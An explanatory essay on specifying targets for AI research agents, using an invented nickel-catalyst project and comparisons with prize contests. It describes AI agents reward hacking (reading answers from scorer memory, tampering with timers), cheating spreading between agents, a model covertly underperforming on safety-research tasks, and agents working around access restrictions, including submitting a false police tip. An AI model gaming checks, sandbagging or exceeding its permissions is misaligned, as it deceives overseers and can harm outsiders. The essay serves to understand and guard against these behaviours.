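A made-up example shows how the first kind of leak works. Suppose the task is to find a curve between x = 0 and x = 1 with the lowest possible average height, and that the curve must never go below zero. The best honest answer is a flat line at zero. The verifier checks the height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider the curve

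height = −c × sin²(10πx)

This curve is zero at all 11 points, so it passes, but it is below zero everywhere in between. Its average height is −c/2, so it scores −500,000 when c is one million, and a larger c gives an even lower, better score. Checking 1,000 points would rule out this curve but not one that wiggles faster.

AlphaEvolve can find such a curve through selection alone, without any intention to cheat. If one program's curve happens to dip slightly between two checkpoints, that program scores a little better than the others and the system copies it. Later versions dip further. Selection improves the exploit in the same way it improves legitimate solutions, and the exploit often has more room to improve.

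### How often agents cheat

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published some of the first clear figures in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It found that OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, reward hacked in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on a broad set of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see how the research tasks were scored.

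In one of these tasks, o3 had to make a program run faster. Its code searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned that. It also interfered with the timer. When METR described this behaviour to o3 and asked ten times whether it fitted what the user wanted, o3 answered no every time. Since the model could recognise the user's aim when asked, ignorance of that aim does not explain what it did.

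Those figures are now old, and they come from agents working alone. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) studies agents that can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued to cheat in new tasks.

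Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose 2% of the agents in such a network, about five, start cheating on their own, and each has four honest neighbours. If 44% of those neighbours copy them, about nine more agents will cheat. If each of those nine has three more honest neighbours, another 12 will cheat at the same rate. The spread would slow only when cheats started to run out of honest neighbours. Real networks will differ, but a low cheating rate among isolated agents is a poor guide to what a large group will do.

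OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked in this kind of group, and the company deliberately passed ideas between groups. Lean would have rejected a false proof no matter how many agents accepted it. Most research has no check that strict, and sharing ideas between agents would spread a trick as easily as a good idea.

### Work that the score does not record

An agent can also do poor work without cheating if nobody measures the part it does badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that none met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

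On Epoch's tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, yet the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A sponsor who used the index to choose between them would have missed a 17-point difference in the work it was buying. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the gap might be smaller or even reversed on tasks from other organisations.

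A fixed criterion would miss most of the weaknesses Epoch found. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to tell which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model judge a contest it has entered.

In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research and about 16% in matched tasks described as research to make models more capable. It did not say that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI ran the tests after staff noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles.

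The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been the right response to many of them. A sponsor would notice an open refusal but could mistake a poor result for an honest failure. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful results, but the company did not find the exact cause.

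If entrants keep failing, a contest sponsor will usually conclude that the target is too hard, as discouraged teams do in models of dynamic contests. AI agents create a new problem for sponsors, who also have to consider that the agents could have done better.

### How agents differ from human competitors

Human teams also exploit scoring rules, as the Virtual Cell Challenge showed, so AI agents differ from them largely in degree. Good evidence supports some of these differences, but their implications for a sponsor are mostly inference.

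| | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | About 10,000 agents worked at once on Navier–Stokes. The Ansari XPRIZE drew 26 teams, and one attempted the feat | Agents will find rare flaws that a human contest would probably never expose |
| Speed | The proof took 88 hours, and the Lean version another 17 | A sponsor may have no time to notice a fault and correct it |
| Reputation | o3 cheated in ways that it recognised as unwanted | Fear of disgrace restrains the company running the agents more than the agents |
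| Rules | Rejecting one agent's cheat did little to deter others in Vaid's experiments | Penalties after the event will work less well than they do on people |

More attempts make it more likely that someone will find a flaw in the criterion. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a flaw by accident, the chance that anyone finds it is less than 3% with 26 independent attempts, but with 10,000 it is practically certain. Agents that run on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so 10,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts. But once one agent has found the flaw, the others can learn of it within minutes.

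Luck also becomes a bigger problem with many attempts. If the test has a random error of two points, the top-scoring of 10,000 equally good entries will look nearly eight points better than it is. With 20 entries, the overstatement would be about half as large.

Because AI agents work quickly, prize organizers have to be ready for exploits before the agents start. Arc had months to notice that entrants were exploiting its scores and to add a second prize in response. The Clay Institute's two-year wait protects it from paying for a mistaken proof, but doesn't change what the agents work on in the meantime.

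The evidence on reputation is the weakest, because nobody has run the same contest with people and agents and compared how often they cheat, and o3 is an old model. A manufacturer at an English agricultural show had a reputation to protect among farmers, and a mathematician who publishes careless work risks losing the respect of colleagues. An agent has no career, so concern for reputation can restrain it only through its developer. Huiberts complains that it did not restrain OpenAI either, because the company does not depend on journals as academics do.

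The score is not the only thing that affects how well agents work. GPT-6 Astra was told to do the task well, but it did worse when it had doubts about the purpose of the work. People have such doubts too, but a team that disapproves of a prize normally doesn't enter.

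## Writing a target for an AI research agent

A sponsor that runs its own AI research agent has not promised anyone a reward, unlike one that offers a prize. It can change the target after a failed run, or reject a result that meets every written condition, without any competitor losing their savings. The sponsor can therefore rely more on its own judgement of the result than the Board of Longitude fairly could. But an agent can spend money, send messages and start other programs while it works, so the target has to cover what the agent may do as well as what it should produce.

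### From the aim to a criterion

Suppose a company makes a drug ingredient by joining two molecules, A and B, with a palladium catalyst, which speeds up the reaction without being used up. Palladium is expensive, so the company wants an AI agent to find a replacement based on nickel, a much cheaper metal. The agent can read papers, run simulations and send recipes to a robotic laboratory. All the figures in this example are invented.

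The obvious instruction is to find a nickel catalyst that gives a yield of at least 90%, where

yield = product obtained ÷ most product the starting material could give

The company's broader aim is to make the ingredient more cheaply in its existing plant, without making the product less pure or the work more dangerous. The table lists what the yield doesn't measure.

| What the yield omits | How a 90% result could still be useless | What the company does |
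|---|---|---|
| Amount of catalyst | The recipe needs one nickel atom for every two molecules of A | Allows one per 100 |
| Cost of the whole catalyst | The organic molecule that holds the nickel in place costs more than palladium | Caps the total at $10 per kilogram of product |
| Use of B | A large excess of B raises the yield on A and goes to waste | Allows 1.1 molecules of B for each A |
| Time and heat | The reaction takes a week | Allows 12 hours at up to 80 °C |
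| Repeatability | The recipe worked once | Has another laboratory repeat it |
| Hazards, waste and patents | The plant cannot legally or safely use the recipe | Asks people to review it |

A condition belongs in the criterion if a laboratory can check it cheaply. Otherwise, a reviewer should judge it. A long list of conditions can leave a prize unclaimed, as the Rockefeller Foundation found, but the danger is smaller with an AI agent. If the agent fails, the company has lost a few weeks and can relax the conditions one at a time.

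### Choosing the number

The company next has to choose between a threshold and a score that keeps rising with the yield. At a perfect yield, its starting materials would cost $400 per kilogram of product. The palladium process has a yield of 92% and spends $60 per kilogram on the catalyst, so it costs

400 ÷ 0.92 + 60 = about $495

With a $10 nickel catalyst, the company breaks even at a yield of about 83%. At 90% it saves $40 per kilogram, and at 95% it would save another $23.

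Extra yield beyond 90% is therefore worth something, and a score would reflect that. But a score would also give the agent a reason to keep raising the measured yield, even though the measurement has errors. The company chooses the threshold because $40 is enough to justify changing the plant, and its chemists can improve the recipe later.

Measurement error still matters. Suppose a single yield measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the agent tries 200 catalysts whose true yield is 85%. There is a 71% chance that at least one will measure at 90% or more. If another laboratory then averages three fresh measurements, an 85% catalyst will pass less than once in 100,000 attempts. A catalyst with a true yield of 90% will pass only half the time, so the agent needs to aim a little higher. At a true yield of 92%, the chance of passing is 96%.

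### Permitted means

The company gives the agent 5,000 hours of computing, 300 laboratory runs and eight weeks. It also lists the tools and data the agent may use, because a list of forbidden actions would be much longer and would always miss some.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows what an agent may do if nobody draws these limits, or if nobody enforces them. The October report covers four kinds of action by the company's Claude models:

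- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a fee or an access token to reach data;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Each of these could arise in the catalyst project. The agent might need a paywalled paper, a chemical it can get only through a supplier's order form, or an earlier slot on the laboratory's scheduling server.

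In one case, Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in a form there suggesting that it might have information. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that it never reached investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Because the pages were chosen at random, nobody had decided beforehand which sites were suitable.

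Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A written rule would not have been enough in those cases, because Claude got past a restriction that was already in place. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models.

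The catalyst company can do much the same. It gives the agent a stored copy of the chemical literature and no internet connection, and the laboratory's software blocks any run after the 300th. The stored copy will sometimes lack a useful paper, so the agent can ask a chemist to fetch one. The company also has to make stopping an acceptable result. If the agent scores no better for reporting that it was blocked than for failing, it has a reason to look for a way around the limits.

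### The final wording

The company gives the agent this target:

1. The aim is to replace palladium in our plant at lower cost, without making the product less pure or the work more dangerous. If these instructions conflict with the aim, stop and ask.
2. Submit one written recipe for joining A and B with a nickel catalyst. It passes if an outside laboratory, using its own chemicals, follows it three times and gets an average yield of at least 90%. The laboratory will weigh the dried product, which must be at least 99% pure.
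3. The recipe may use one nickel atom per 100 molecules of A, 1.1 molecules of B per molecule of A, 12 hours and 80 °C. At listed prices, the catalyst may cost $10 per kilogram of product.
4. Use only the project's computing account, the robotic laboratory and the supplied literature, up to 5,000 hours and 300 runs. These limits also cover every program or agent that you start.
5. If a restriction blocks you, stop that line of work and report it. The report will not count against you.
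6. Stop when you submit the recipe or after eight weeks, whichever comes first. Hand over the records of every run, including failures and anything unexpected.
7. Two chemists who had no part in setting up the agent will review hazards, waste, patents and the records. They may reject a recipe that passes.

This target still has several flaws. The worst is that the reviewers look for hazards only after the outside laboratory has run the recipe three times and the robot may have run it dozens of times. A chemist should approve the list of chemicals before the agent starts, and the reviewers should read the recipe before anyone else follows it.

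Palladium could also get back in as a contaminant in the nickel salt, and it is so active that even traces may catalyze some of the reaction. An agent that tries salts from ten suppliers and keeps the best one could unintentionally choose the most contaminated. The outside laboratory would usually expose this by using its own chemicals, unless the recipe names the supplier. The company should therefore have the laboratory buy high-purity nickel from a different supplier and measure the palladium in it.

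"Listed prices" is weak too, because a catalogue may show an old price or one for a quantity that nobody can buy. A supplier's written quote for a year's supply would be better. The purity test needs to measure what fraction of the powder's weight is product, since some common tests do not detect trapped solvent or salt.

An agent could influence the judge through the recipe itself. If the outside laboratory uses an AI system to read recipes or record results, text in the recipe could change how that system behaves. A fixed form that accepts only quantities, temperatures and times would remove most of this risk.

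### Does a threshold give the agent a reason to stop?

The wording gives no extra credit for a yield of 96%, so an agent that cares only about passing has no reason to improve a recipe that has passed. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. People rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. For example, someone selling a house may accept the first offer above $300,000 without waiting for other offers.

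Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a broader case for limited goals in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014 that protecting themselves and acquiring resources would help intelligent systems achieve a wide range of goals. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation program has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, so acquiring computers for next year would be a waste of effort, however intelligent the program was. Drexler thinks essentially all practical tasks have similar limits, or can have them, and that developers can train systems not to waste resources on anything else.

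Drexler also repeats an observation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that makes the problem harder. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it.

Some evidence from 2026 fits both points. In September, Anthropic assessed several incidents in which Claude models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and did not try to coordinate with other agents, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. But having a narrow goal did not make Claude Mythos 5's methods safe. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

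### The price of four percentage points

A threshold limits how good the result has to be, but not how certain the agent should be of reaching it. Suppose a pass is worth $1 million to the company and the agent has three plans. The right-hand columns show each plan's expected value, minus any charge for computing.

| Plan | Chance of passing | Computing hours | No charge | 1 cent an hour | $2 an hour |
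|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the most promising recipes | 95% | 1,000 | $950,000 | $949,990 | $948,000 |
| Simulate every candidate in detail | 99% | 100,000 | $990,000 | $989,000 | $790,000 |
| Use every computer within reach | 99.9% | 10 million | $999,000 | $899,000 | −$19 million |

An agent that is rewarded only for passing will choose the third plan, because 99.9% is better than 99% or 95%. If each hour costs it one cent, it will choose the second. It prefers the first plan to the second once the price of the extra hours exceeds the value of the extra four percentage points:

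price per hour > (0.04 × $1,000,000) ÷ 99,000 = about 40 cents

In this example, charging the agent $2 an hour is easily enough, but the charge needed depends on the value given to a pass. If the company had told the agent that passing was worth $100 million, the charge would have to exceed $40 an hour.

A price also works only on resources that appear in the accounts. If the third plan uses somebody else's computers, the agent may record no cost. Claude did something similar on a small scale when it avoided a fee to access data. If the company controls the computers, a firm limit of 5,000 hours excludes the two larger plans, whatever the agent thinks a pass is worth. But a limit alone gives the agent no reason to leave hours unused, since each one might slightly raise its chance of passing. The company should therefore set both a limit and a price.

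### Satisficers and maximisers

The company could instead tell the agent that a 95% chance of passing is enough. All three plans would then qualify, so the agent would have no reason to prefer or avoid the expensive ones.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer, an agent that settles for reaching a target score, is about as dangerous as a maximiser, which always takes the option with the highest expected score. If a satisficer can change its own program, an easy way to reach its target may be to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser will do at least as well on average, so this change can be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

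A reader called BruceyB supplied an example. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. A game show tosses a coin, and if she loses she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because it meets her target, so her expected prize before the toss is

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

This is too low. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, which raises the expected prize to 9. Becoming a maximiser is then the only way for her to meet a modest target.

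Other readers objected that the argument depends on how Armstrong defines a satisficer. Sally still values a tenth paperclip but settles for nine. If she placed no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, she would gain nothing by changing. One reader proposed an agent that loses value both for overshooting and for using resources, and so would strictly prefer to stay as it was. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser, with an upper limit on its score. That seems right, and it brings back the problem of the 99% plan, because an agent whose score cannot rise above "passed" can still use any amount of resources to make sure it has passed.

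Many sponsors will let a research agent start other agents, though few will let it rewrite its own program. If a catalyst agent tells 50 helpers to get the highest yield they can, it has created 50 maximisers, and some may keep running after the main agent has finished. The fourth condition in the company's wording therefore applies the same limits to everything the agent starts. The company also needs to be able to shut all of it down at the end date.

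### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's proposal, called a quantilizer, limits how hard the agent searches for a high score. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, introduces it with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. Taylor presented the idea at a workshop in 2016.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan before the agent looks at the scores. In the catalyst project this could be how often a competent chemist would choose each plan. The agent ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by those probabilities. No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was at the start:

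chance of choosing a plan ≤ base probability ÷ q

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest score cheats. A maximiser always chooses it. If q is 1%, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans and has a 1% chance of cheating. If q is 10%, the chance falls to 0.1%, but the typical plan it picks is not as good.

The protection depends on the base distribution. If 5% of the plans in it cheat and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q at 5% will always cheat. A sponsor would get little protection from a distribution built on the behaviour of AI agents that often exploit their tests. Repeated choices also weaken the protection. An agent that makes 1,000 separate choices, each with a 0.1% chance of serious harm, has a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

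The inequality also limits the chance of success. If only one in 10,000 of a competent chemist's plans would find the catalyst, a quantilizer with q set to 1% will find it at most 1% of the time. Quantilizers therefore suit work that people can already do fairly well, but are a poor choice for the breakthroughs that sponsors most want from agents.

Somebody also has to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies similar agents whose reward signal may be wrong, and leaves open when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilizers in a mathematical analysis of which decision rules tend to lead agents to seek power. The analysis suggests that picking at random from the better options is not safe by itself. It starts with every option equally likely, so it is less worrying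 for a quantilizer that starts from what careful people do.

For the catalyst, a resource limit and a short list of permitted methods probably give more protection than a quantilizer, and the company can check that both are working.

### Who chooses the next target

All these limits end with the task. If a person chooses what the agent does after it finds the catalyst, the agent has a series of separate jobs. If the agent chooses, it might go from a 90% yield to 95%, then to a better solvent, then to a faster laboratory, while following the rules set for each project. If each project needs twice as much computing time as the last, ten doublings turn 5,000 hours into more than 5 million. To prevent this, the company needs a budget for the whole series as well as for each task.

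In the summer of 2026, the science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve a problem from theoretical physics. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude solved it a month later. The task was to calculate, to a very high order of correction, a formula for how particles scatter in a simplified theory. Von Hippel had attempted something similar, and he wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation, since nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until somebody finds it. Claude did the calculation, but von Hippel had used his years of experience to decide which calculation would be informative.

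Drexler's view implies that research can usually be divided in this way. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate", most of them fairly narrow. Drexler includes even the work around the research, such as asking users what they need, choosing systems and checking quality. In Drexler's view, basic research needs only loose human guidance, while applications need much closer guidance.

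That is plausible for the catalyst, since only the company knows what its plant can use. But Drexler accepts that many limited tasks can together produce a general drift towards acquiring resources, as firms in an economy do without anyone planning it. Even if such a system has no will of its own, as Drexler argues, a sponsor paying for the computers would still need to monitor the total resources it uses.

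Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone argument, however, is a reason not to divide research into tasks with fixed criteria. If important discoveries often come from results that nobody was looking for, this approach will miss some of them. Suppose in run 212 the nickel turns A into an unexpected compound that might make a better drug. The yield of the intended product is zero, so the agent moves on. Under the company's wording, the agent records the result, but a chemist still has to notice it.

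This is manageable with 300 runs. If 2% of them produce something odd, the chemist has six results to read. With 100,000 runs there would be 2,000, and reading them at 15 minutes each would take more than 12 weeks of full-time work. The company will be tempted to let an agent pick out the interesting ones, but the agent would then be helping to choose the next target. Epoch AI found that recent models struggled to tell which results mattered, which is a reason to be careful about this.

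A reasonable compromise is for the agent to rank the odd results and for the chemist to read the top 50, plus 50 chosen at random from the other 1,950. If the random sample contains nothing interesting, the unread results could still include more than 100 interesting ones, because 50 is a small sample. If the sample contains several, the agent's ranking is missing results a chemist would want to pursue, and the company should not yet let the agent propose its next project.
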